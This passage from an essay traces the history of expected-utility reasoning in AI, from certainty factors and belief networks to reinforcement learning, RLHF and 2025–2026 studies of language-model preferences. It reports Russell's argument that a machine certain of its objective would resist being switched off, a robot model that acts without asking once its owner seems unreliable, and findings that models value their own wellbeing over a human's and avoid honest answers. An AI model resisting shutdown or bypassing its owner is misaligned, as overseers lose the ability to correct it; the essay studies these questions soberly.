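The newscast makes it more likely that the alarm rang but less likely that there was a burglar, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Certainty factors wrongly raise the belief in a burglary, since the rule from "alarm" to "burglary" applies regardless of why Holmes believes the alarm rang. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary doesn't help, because the newscast would then make Holmes doubt a burglary even if nobody had telephoned. To get every case right, the programmer would need a separate rule for every combination of evidence.

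Rules of this kind also count the same evidence more than once. If radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths at Chernobyl, and each report has a certainty factor of 0.5, the combined factor is 0.875, even if all three copied one source. In 1992 Shortliffe himself set out the method's limits, with Heckerman, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

### The case for probability

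The first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence met in 1985. According to Simon Parsons, its founders felt that the rest of the field was not considering probability fairly. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that AI's new schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed".

Peter Cheeseman worked at SRI International, a contract research institute in California. He thought his opponents had confused probabilities with frequencies. If a probability is a frequency, a program needs records of many patients with the same combination of symptoms, and there are usually few or none. If a probability is instead a degree of belief given the evidence, an expert can supply it without such records.

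MYCIN's developers had described an expert who agreed that three observations supported streptococcus to degree 0.7, but refused to say that they also supported the opposite to degree 0.3. They concluded that a program should keep evidence for and against a hypothesis separate. Cheeseman replied that they had overlooked the probability of streptococcus before the observations. If that probability was 1% and rose to 70%, the observations multiplied the odds by 231. The remaining 30% is what is left of the initial 99% probability that the organism was not streptococcus, so it isn't evidence against streptococcus.

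Cheeseman's answer is convincing, but another of his arguments takes more for granted. He gave a six a one-in-six probability on both a normal die and a die loaded in an unknown direction. He held that the difference between the dice matters only to someone who can collect more evidence before deciding. People who share the preferences of Ellsberg's respondents would rather bet on the normal die. Cheeseman's argument assumes that this preference is wrong, so it gives them no reason to change it.

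Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, made the calculations practical. Pearl (1986) wanted to model how people combine information from several sources into a coherent interpretation. His belief networks represent each uncertain fact as a point, usually with arrows from causes to effects. In Holmes's network, burglary and earthquake point to the alarm, the alarm points to the two calls, and the earthquake points to the newscast. Holmes only has to estimate how probable each fact is given each possible state of its direct causes, so he supplies 12 numbers instead of the 63 he would need to cover every combination of the six facts. Good had published a version of the idea in 1961, two years after he left GCHQ.

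Belief networks also let experts state what they know best. A physician can usually estimate how often a disease causes a symptom more easily than how strongly the symptom suggests the disease, because the second estimate also depends on how common the disease and the symptom's other possible causes are.

Large, densely connected networks can still take too long to solve. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) argued that a rough method may then have a higher expected utility than a complete analysis that arrives late. He wanted the program itself to choose between such methods by maximising expected utility.

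Horvitz, Breese and Henrion (1988), in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, brought these lines of work together and argued for using utilities as well as probabilities. They recommended influence diagrams, which are belief networks with added nodes for decisions and the value of their results. The example in the 1991 version of their paper is a patient with heart disease. The decisions are whether to image the arteries and whether to operate, and the value depends on years of life, quality of life and cost.

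Henrion and colleagues argued that every scheme for reasoning under uncertainty makes assumptions about starting probabilities and independence, and that rule-based programs make these assumptions without stating them. By leaving out starting probabilities, MYCIN in effect treated all infections as equally common. The evidence that probability improved programs was encouraging but mixed. When PATHFINDER, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, was changed to a probabilistic interpretation, an expert who didn't know which version he was judging noticed the improvement at once. But a probabilistic version of a large general-medicine program did only about as well as the original on a set of test cases.

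### Treating a patient who may be ill

A simple decision shows what utilities add. Suppose that treatment is worth 4 to a patient who is ill and −1 to one who is healthy, because of its side effects, and that doing nothing is worth 0 in either case. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, then

expected utility of treating = 4p − 1 × (1 − p) = 5p − 1.

This is above zero when p is greater than 0.2, so the doctor should treat any patient whose chance of being ill is more than 20%. In general, the threshold is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating an ill one.

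A rule to treat only illnesses that are more likely than not would leave a patient with a 30% chance of illness untreated. If treating an ill patient gains 4 units and treating a healthy one loses 1, treating 100 such patients gains 30 × 4 = 120 and loses 70, for a net gain of 50, while following the rule gains nothing.

Now add a test that is positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, or a certainty factor of 0.78, whoever takes the test. But two patients with different starting probabilities need different treatment:

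| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of illness before the test | 30% | 2% |
| Chance after a positive result | 66% | 8% |
| Chance after a negative result | 5% | 0.3% |
| Best decision | Treat if positive | Never treat |
| Value of the test | 0.44 | 0 |

Without the test, the doctor would treat the first patient, for an expected utility of 0.5. With the test, she would treat only after a positive result, for an expected utility of 0.27 × 4 − 0.14 × 1 = 0.94. The test is therefore worth doing if its drawbacks reduce expected utility by less than 0.44. A positive result would make illness four times as likely in the second patient, but the test has no value there because the doctor would make the same decision whatever the result.

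Changing the utilities can also change the decision when the probabilities stay the same. If the treatment were much harsher, and worth −16 to a healthy patient, the threshold would rise to 16/20 = 0.8, and the doctor should not treat the first patient even after a positive test. A program that recommends treatment at a fixed level of certainty therefore has built-in weights for the two possible mistakes, treating a healthy patient and leaving a sick one untreated, even if nobody chose them. An influence diagram makes the programmer write these weights down. Henrion and colleagues intended them to be the individual patient's, but the calculation would work equally well with a hospital's or an insurer's.

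### Rational agents and the best program for a machine

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig extended expected utility from medical programs to the definition of the whole field in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). Russell and Norvig sorted existing definitions of AI by whether they concerned thinking or acting, and whether the standard was human or ideally rational, then chose rational action. Their ideal rational agent takes whatever action is expected to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge.

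Russell and Norvig thought this standard was clearer than human behaviour and more general than correct logic, since someone who pulls a hand off a hot stove acts rationally without deducing anything. The definition also covered programs that never calculate a utility. A search program or a logical planner counts as rational if its actions do well enough by the measure, so the book could include both the symbolic methods of the previous decades and belief networks under one definition. That probably helped the definition to spread, since researchers could accept it without abandoning their own methods. More than 1,500 universities have used the book. Haddawy (1999), in *Introduction to This Special Issue*, described a surge of interest in Bayesian decision theory within AI over the previous five years.

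In the same year as the textbook, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, pointed out that no machine can meet the ideal in any but trivial settings, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program might be certain to find the right move eventually but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Good's type II rationality counts the cost of thinking, but deciding how much to think can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore asked which program is best, instead of which action. A program is bounded optimal if it solves

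maximise V(l, M, E) over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V is the utility of what happens when the machine runs that program in environment E.

One of their examples has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle one has an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure's expected quality would be 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, compared with 0.375 for the middle one. The best program therefore depends on the hardware as well as the task.

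Russell and Subramanian credited Simon with seeing the problem, but said that satisficing had not produced a general method for designing agents. Even so, their own all-purpose program uses his aspiration level in some settings to decide when to stop. Bounded optimality does not require perfect choices, but it is still constrained optimisation, and someone still has to supply the value function V.

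### The acknowledgements

The patrons of this work were different from those of the 1940s and 1950s. The table lists the support that the main papers acknowledge:

| Work | Military | Medical | Space | Civilian science | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheeseman, 1985 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pearl, 1986 | – | – | – | National Science Foundation | – |
| Horvitz, 1987 | – | National Library of Medicine; National Institutes of Health (computing) | NASA | – | – |
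| Heckerman, about 1990 | – | National Cancer Institute | – | – | – |
| Henrion and colleagues, 1991 | – | National Library of Medicine | NASA | National Science Foundation | Rockwell |
| Russell and Subramanian, 1995 | – | – | – | National Science Foundation; Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council | NEC |

The table lists no funders in its military column. The list is short, and the funders of the 1991 article may not all have supported the 1988 paper it was based on. Rockwell, which built the Space Shuttle, was also a defence contractor and built the B-1 bomber. Even so, medical and civilian science funders clearly paid for more of the work in these papers than the armed forces did.

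ARPA had a larger part in developing the tools. According to Stanford Research Institute's *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, ARPA paid the institute (later SRI International) $155,000 between June 1974 and September 1975 for work led by James Matheson. The project was meant to automate the modelling of complicated decisions, and it produced the influence diagram. Ronald Howard and Matheson cite the project's 1976 report in *Influence Diagrams*, the article that made the method widely known. ARPA had paid for a central tool of the 1988 paper more than ten years before AI researchers adopted it.

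In the 1980s the agency also supported alternatives to probability. It sponsored *Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a University of Massachusetts project on keeping track of the reasons for a belief instead of reducing them to a number, an approach Cheeseman had criticised by name. The agency also funded Doyle (1983), who wanted expert systems to rely on reasoned assumptions. This funding does not suggest that the agency was steering AI towards expected utility.

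Direct military influence on the adoption of expected utility therefore looks weak, but indirect influence is easier to see. Horvitz justified maximising expected utility by citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and researchers who wanted a ready-made theory of decisions adopted one that defence money had helped to develop and spread. Their own main reason for adopting it was that certainty factors gave wrong answers to problems such as those involving burglar alarms.

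### Russell's objection to the standard model

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell criticised part of the definition he had helped to establish. He objected to what he called the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He found the same model in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics, where the objective may be a cost, a sum of rewards, a loss or a measure of welfare. His criticism therefore also applies to Wald's loss function and Bellman's rewards.

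Russell complains that people can't state their objectives completely and correctly. Dantzig could ignore a diet that included 500 gallons of vinegar, but a much more capable machine that was certain of its objective would have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it, since it couldn't achieve that objective if someone switched it off.

Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want and having it learn from their behaviour. In one of his examples, a robot is considering booking a hotel for its owner. As far as it knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10, compared with 0 for switching itself off. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and otherwise nothing happens. Asking therefore has an expected utility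 of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the robot does best by giving her the chance to stop it.

The robot is still maximising expected utility. It now averages over possible utility functions as well as possible outcomes:

choose the action a that maximises Σ P(u) Σ P(x | a)u(x),

where the first sum runs over the utility functions u that the owner might have and the second over the outcomes x. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern are untouched, and the machine defers to its owner only because her answer is useful information.

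The robot's deference is therefore conditional. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the booking is worth to her. Asking is then worth 18 − 26e, so the robot does better by booking without asking once she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. It also gains nothing by asking if it is certain that she would approve. The repair depends on the machine starting with sensible beliefs about human preferences and a sound account of how people's behaviour reveals them. If either is badly wrong, the machine may become confident about the wrong objective.

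The textbook has changed accordingly. In the preface to the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig write that earlier editions defined the goal of AI as building systems that try to maximise expected utility, with the objective supplied by the designers. They no longer assume that the objective is fixed or that the machine knows it. They say this standard model has been a useful guide for research so far but is probably the wrong one in the long run. The chapter on simple decisions still presents choosing the action with the highest expected utility as the rule for students to follow, and now includes a section on what to do when the preferences are unknown.

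## Learning from reward, from an Air Force contract to language models

Russell's criticism of fixed objectives also applies to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Developers now use it to train language models. Its modern form began with an Air Force contract, and an Air Force scientist proposed maximising something.

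### Klopf's pleasure-seeking neurons

Harry Klopf worked on machine intelligence at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. In a 1972 monograph, he argued that the main goal of living things is to keep certain internal quantities as high as possible, a condition he called heterostasis. The common view was that living things aim at homeostasis, in which temperature and other vital quantities stay within safe limits, but Klopf thought this was only a subgoal.

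He believed that even single neurons pursue this goal, with excitation as their pleasure and inhibition as their pain. *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981) quotes the rule he proposed. If more excitation reaches a neuron within about a second after it fires, the excitatory connections that made it fire grow stronger, so it becomes more likely to fire in the same circumstances. If inhibition follows instead, the active inhibitory connections grow stronger, and the neuron becomes less likely to fire. Psychologists had long applied a similar rule, the law of effect, to whole animals, which tend to repeat actions that bring satisfaction and drop those that bring discomfort.

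The Air Force paid the University of Massachusetts at Amherst to find out whether the theory had merit. Contract F33615-77-C-1191 ran from September 1977 to August 1980. Its stated aim was to study whether goal-seeking components could form machines capable of understanding images, recognising speech and making decisions. Three professors directed the project. Andrew Barto, a new postdoctoral researcher, and Richard Sutton, a graduate student with a degree in psychology, were the final report's principal authors.

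Barto describes the contract's terms in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, an article in Communications of the ACM that he wrote after he and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award. The Air Force required only annual reports and a final report. Barto felt no pressure to publish or go to conferences, and the professors gave the two newcomers "nearly complete freedom". Barto was arguing for federal spending on basic research, so he had a reason to stress this freedom, but the 1981 report supports his account. Its foreword describes much of the work as exploratory, and its table of contents covers animal conditioning, neural networks and cooperation in games, with no mention of weapons.

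The Air Force influenced the content of the research more directly here than in most of the earlier cases, because Klopf was on its staff and the research question came from his theory. But the theory was Klopf's own and well outside the mainstream, and there is no sign that the Air Force as an institution was interested in whether neurons seek pleasure. The idea of a machine that learns from reward was also older than Klopf's theory. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, quotes a 1948 design by Turing in which a pleasure signal makes the machine's tentative choices permanent and a pain signal cancels them.

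Barto and Sutton took from Klopf the distinction between a reward and an error. Most learning programs of the time corrected errors, so someone had to supply the right answer for each training example. A reward only evaluates what the system did. Barto compares it to a film's score on a review website, which shows the director how well the film did but not what would have made it better. Because a reward can be given without knowing the right behaviour, a designer can train a system to do things that nobody can demonstrate.

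The 1981 report was more cautious about maximising than much of the later work. Barto and Sutton assumed that a system ranks its possible inputs by preference, and that a utility function often represents this ranking. But they noted that when several measures matter, one input may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, and they called the theory of such cases "extremely relevant" to their research. They also left aside preferences about whole sequences of inputs, to keep the discussion simple. Researchers returned to both complications about forty years later.

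### Temporal-difference learning

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A player may lose a game on the fortieth move because of a mistake on the tenth. Sutton's 1984 dissertation developed a way to deal with this, temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one. Write V(s) for the estimated total of discounted future rewards from state s. When the system moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, it changes its estimate as follows:

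V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of each correction. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose the owner of the machine that earns 10 per period until it wears out doesn't know how likely it is to wear out. She guesses that a good machine is worth 70 and a worn one 60, and she updates her guesses using a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. She runs a good machine for one period, earns 10 and finds it still good. The error is 10 + 0.9 × 70 − 70 = 3, so she raises her estimate for a good machine by 0.1 × 3, to 70.3. If the machine had worn out, the error would have been 10 + 0.9 × 60 − 70 = −6, and she would have lowered the estimate to 69.4.

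The machine has a one-in-five chance of wearing out, so the average error is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and her estimate tends to rise. If she always repairs worn machines, the average error reaches zero when her estimates are 77.1 for a good machine and 64.4 for a worn one. These values solve the Bellman equation, and she can approach them without knowing the probability of wear.

Barto and Sutton did not start from Bellman's work, and their method turned out to resemble one that Arthur Samuel of IBM had used in the 1950s for a program that learned to play checkers. Samuel's program adjusted its score for the current position towards its score for positions further ahead. Barto found no reference to Bellman in Samuel's publications or to Samuel in Bellman's, and thinks that early AI and operations research had too little contact. AI researchers also saw little use for dynamic programming in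 learning, because it works backwards from the end while experience runs forwards.

Paul Werbos had connected dynamic programming with learning in 1977. Chris Watkins developed the link in his 1989 doctoral thesis in psychology at Cambridge, which also introduced Q-learning. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, credits him with both. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state:

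Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions b available in the next state. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, report Watkins's proof that these estimates converge on the correct values if the system keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The system then has the best policy for a Markov decision process whose probabilities nobody has told it.

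From then on, researchers could describe a system inspired by pleasure-seeking neurons as one that maximises the expected discounted sum of future reward. Barto writes in his Communications of the ACM article that he and his colleagues made the change to "speak the language" of established subjects such as optimal control, so that experts in them would take an interest. The Air Force had paid for Bellman's work at RAND and for the tests of Klopf's theory, and it was still funding Barto in 1991, alongside the National Science Foundation. But Watkins was a British student, Sutton had moved to a telephone company's laboratory, and there is no sign in the 1981 report or Barto's recollections that the Air Force asked anyone to combine the two lines of work.

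The combination could handle problems too large for Bellman's method. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Barto calculated that one pass through them by conventional dynamic programming would have taken more than 1,000 years on the fastest computers of the early 1990s. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned from more than a million games against itself and came to play nearly as well as the best human players.

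### The reward hypothesis

Sutton later proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as preferences among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and among lotteries over histories.

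If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require a record of everything that has ever happened. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and this takes a fifth axiom. Utility must have the form

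u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. Starting with t can therefore reduce the difference in value between two continuations, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

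A preference for variety violates the fifth axiom. Someone who would rather eat Italian food tomorrow if she eats Thai tonight, and Thai tomorrow if she eats Italian tonight, reverses her ranking of tomorrow's meals depending on what she eats tonight.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that some tasks of this sort have no Markov reward. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller case makes the difficulty easy to check. Suppose a lorry travels back and forth between a northern and a southern depot and can deliver either fuel or food at each. The planner wants one depot to get fuel and the other to get food, and doesn't mind which. Write n₁ and n₂ for the rewards for delivering fuel and food in the north, and s₁ and s₂ for the same deliveries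 in the south:

| Plan | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel north, food south | Yes | n₁ + s₂ |
| Food north, fuel south | Yes | n₂ + s₁ |
| Fuel to both | No | n₁ + s₁ |
| Food to both | No | n₂ + s₂ |

The two acceptable plans have a combined reward of n₁ + n₂ + s₁ + s₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No values of the four numbers can therefore make both acceptable plans score higher than both unacceptable ones. As with the two hungry months, the planner can solve this by adding the previous delivery to the state, if she realises it matters.

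Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that either produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It uses linear programming, Dantzig's subject. Michael Littman, a co-author, acknowledged money from DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, so military agencies have helped pay for proofs of the limits of rewards.

Some goals violate the independence axiom itself. Suppose a planner wants to deliver as many tons as possible while losing no more than one lorry per trip on average:

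| Plan | Tons delivered | Lorries lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 0 |

She prefers A to B, because B exceeds the limit. Suppose she must toss a coin before each trip and use plan C on tails. If she uses A on heads, she delivers 35 tons and loses half a lorry on average. If she uses B on heads, she delivers 50 tons and loses one lorry on average, which is within the limit, so she now prefers B. That reversal violates the independence axiom. Constrained optimisation can therefore conflict with expected-utility maximisation when the limit applies to an average.

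Bowling and colleagues discuss such limits. Their theorem states conditions, and they don't claim that every sensible goal meets them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is more critical and points out that a reward function can't represent goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Barto and Sutton had described partial preferences of this type to the Air Force in 1981.

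### A score from human comparisons

Even if a suitable reward exists, someone has to specify it. Abel and colleagues quote Littman and others, who complain that it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. RAND's analysts had similar trouble putting a value on pilots, and the Navy's analysts had trouble putting one on running out of stock. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind avoided the problem by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which behaviour was better. They fitted a reward to the answers, and about 900 comparisons were enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

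The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. (Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula in 1929 to rank chess players.) It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and only the difference between the scores matters.

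OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model in 2022. Long Ouyang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate answers written by people. Raters then ranked several of its answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give scores that made those rankings as probable as possible. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to solve a problem that is, in simplified form:

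maximise average score − β × (distance from the original model).

The second term makes the language model less likely to drift into strange text that happens to score well, and β sets the strength of this effect. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 how to train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but their method uses the same formula.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters agreed only about 73% of the time. A single score can't record what raters disagree about. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. The difference would be the same whether all 100 people were nearly indifferent and each chose A 60% of the time, or 60 always wanted A and 40 always wanted B.

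Training can then turn a modest majority for A into a model that almost always gives A. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the final stage makes the odds of A 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β at 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time. If the disagreement was between two groups with settled views, the 40 people who wanted B hardly ever get it.

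The comparisons also omit how much people care. If A is worth 1 unit more than B to each of the 60, but 3 units less to each of the 40, choosing A produces a net loss of 60 units, yet the raters' clicks would be the same as if everyone cared equally. Calculating that loss requires a common scale for different people's satisfaction, and Arrow's theorem makes it hard to combine their preferences without one.

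In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues identified a voting rule implicit in this procedure, though the developers may never have chosen one. When raters differ in ways the data don't record and compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. This is the points system that let two officials reverse the ranking of missiles and bombers by changing their minds about submarines.

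By 2026, human comparisons were one of several sources of reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained with automatic rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For its general-purpose model, R1, DeepSeek also used reward models fitted to preferences, because most requests have no answer that a program can check. Other rewards come from AI systems that grade answers against written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. The company said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

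An automatic check avoids disagreements among raters, but somebody still has to decide what to check. A program may pass every test without doing what its user wanted. When an AI system ranks answers, the developer's written principles replace some of the raters' opinions, and the result depends partly on how the system interprets them. Each method still gives developers a number to increase, but most developers are now companies spending their own and their investors' money.

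### Do language models have utility functions?

A system trained to increase a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against treating the reward model as a description of the language model's own values. They tried to infer utilities from the language model's choices, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed for people.

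They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models, which had to answer "A" or "B", and they asked about each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x chosen over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

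where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 unit higher than y and both variances are 1, for example, the language model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew larger. Random answers would produce a cycle, like the one in the officials' votes on weapons, in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also assigned lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

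Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Probably nobody at OpenAI chose these values. RAND's economists had similarly inferred the price of a pilot from generals' decisions, but they could ask the generals whether they agreed with it.

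The study's evidence for completeness is weaker than its evidence for transitivity. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that two outcomes are incomparable. Many models also favour whichever option comes first. When each question is asked in both orders, a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent between the two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues consider this the right interpretation, but the model could equally have no preference at all.

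They found that GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gently, and that this pattern became more common as models grew. This also counts against coherence over time, since such discounting can lead to endless postponement, as it did for the owner of the worn machine.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the outcomes and made seven versions of each, from worst to best, then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed:

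| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models did better when they could reason before answering, but the largest did worse than the middle one both with and without reasoning. The test is strict, because a model can fail a whole sequence of seven versions by giving one different answer in 20 repetitions. Still, it measures something the earlier study didn't, and the results don't support the claim that coherence simply grows with size.

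Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities affect anything besides a model's choices. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The models were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, although such an offer would motivate a person with those preferences. Telling the models directly to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve. The sponsor was fictional, and a real one might have had more effect.

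In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), the models had to carry out the task they picked, so their choices did have consequences. Across 20 models, the more capable ones again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. They were also more likely to pick the shorter version of a job when it was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. By a Bradley–Terry estimate, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The researchers think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for completing tedious work.

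These results can all be true because they concern different kinds of consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) observes that when a model has to answer with a single token, its choices exactly follow a standard economic formula for choice with random variation, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model. Any language model therefore has something like utilities for any single question, and the real test is whether they stay the same when the question changes. The models in that study were coherent about economic matters, but features that should have been irrelevant still affected their choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports a similar problem with prices. In all six models tested, numerical valuations obtained by asking in different ways did not fit a single utility in dollars, and they sometimes differed enough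 to reverse which offer the model preferred.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests checking whether a model's choices satisfy the axioms before fitting a utility function to them. Ajayi and colleagues hope to use their test as a training reward to make models more coherent and so easier to trust. If that works, future models may satisfy the axioms because developers rewarded them for it. Their coherence would then be poor evidence that intelligent systems become expected-utility maximisers without such training.

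## How historians explain the influence of military money

Companies now pay for most language model training, so any military influence on what "rational" means in AI must come largely from ideas the armed forces funded decades ago. Historians agree on much of the record but disagree about what effect the money had. Historians of physics have debated the same question for longer and with better data.

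### What would count as distortion?

In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) presents figures that the historian Paul Forman collected on American physics. Spending on basic research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1949 defence agencies supplied 96% of the money for basic physics at universities, counting the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for nuclear weapons. By 1954 their share had reached 98%, even though the government had set up the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

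Forman argued that military money changed the content of research as well as its scale, at least in quantum electronics, the field behind the laser. The historian Stuart Leslie later made the same argument about MIT and Stanford. Hounshell recounts that Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger replied that Leslie had shown how quickly both universities grew, but not that their research differed from what it would otherwise have been. They thought the money had generously supplemented work already under way. In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles describes how physics flourished and diversified with the defence agencies as its main patrons.

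When the military pays for nearly all of a field, budgets can't show whether it redirected the researchers or paid them to do what they wanted anyway. Physics Today's *Cold War science* mentions a case with better evidence. The historian Benjamin Wilson argues that nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in materials, grew in the early 1960s out of the prospect of shooting down missiles with lasers. On the other side, the historian Joan Bromberg read the papers of physicists in quantum electronics for *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006). She found that those who worked on military devices were pursuing fundamental questions at the same time.

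To show that military money distorted the theory of rationality, a historian would need to show that research changed direction after the money arrived, and ideally compare the funded researchers with similar ones who weren't funded. Most of the mathematics doesn't meet that standard. Bernoulli maximised expected utility in 1738, Wald had his loss function in 1939, and Massé worked out the logic of dynamic programming without American help. Kevles's description fits these cases well.

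Game theory is a better candidate for military influence. *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (Weintraub 2016) reviews Paul Erickson's history of the subject. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had meant game theory as an alternative to the simple optimisation they saw in economics, which they thought too narrow to deal with conflict. Mathematicians working for RAND and the Navy then turned the theory of two-player games into a branch of optimisation. Erickson calls this "a fundamental transformation in the meaning of the theory". The timing and the patrons fit an explanation based on military funding, but the mathematical connection between games and optimisation was real, and von Neumann had suspected it by October 1947. The theory of utility, which is the part AI later used, also did not depend on the change. Economists and behavioural scientists stayed interested in it after the military's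 enthusiasm for games had faded.

Weintraub's review also links utility to the military more directly, through a 1945 study of air warfare by Warren Weaver. Weaver wrote that "military worth" was "closely related to the general concept of utility in economic theory", and he warmly encouraged readers to look up the numerical theory of utility in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. So at least one influential person close to military funding wanted what the theorem offers, a single scale for every outcome. But Weaver wanted to use a theory already in print, and there is no sign that he wanted to change it.

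### Flood's babysitters

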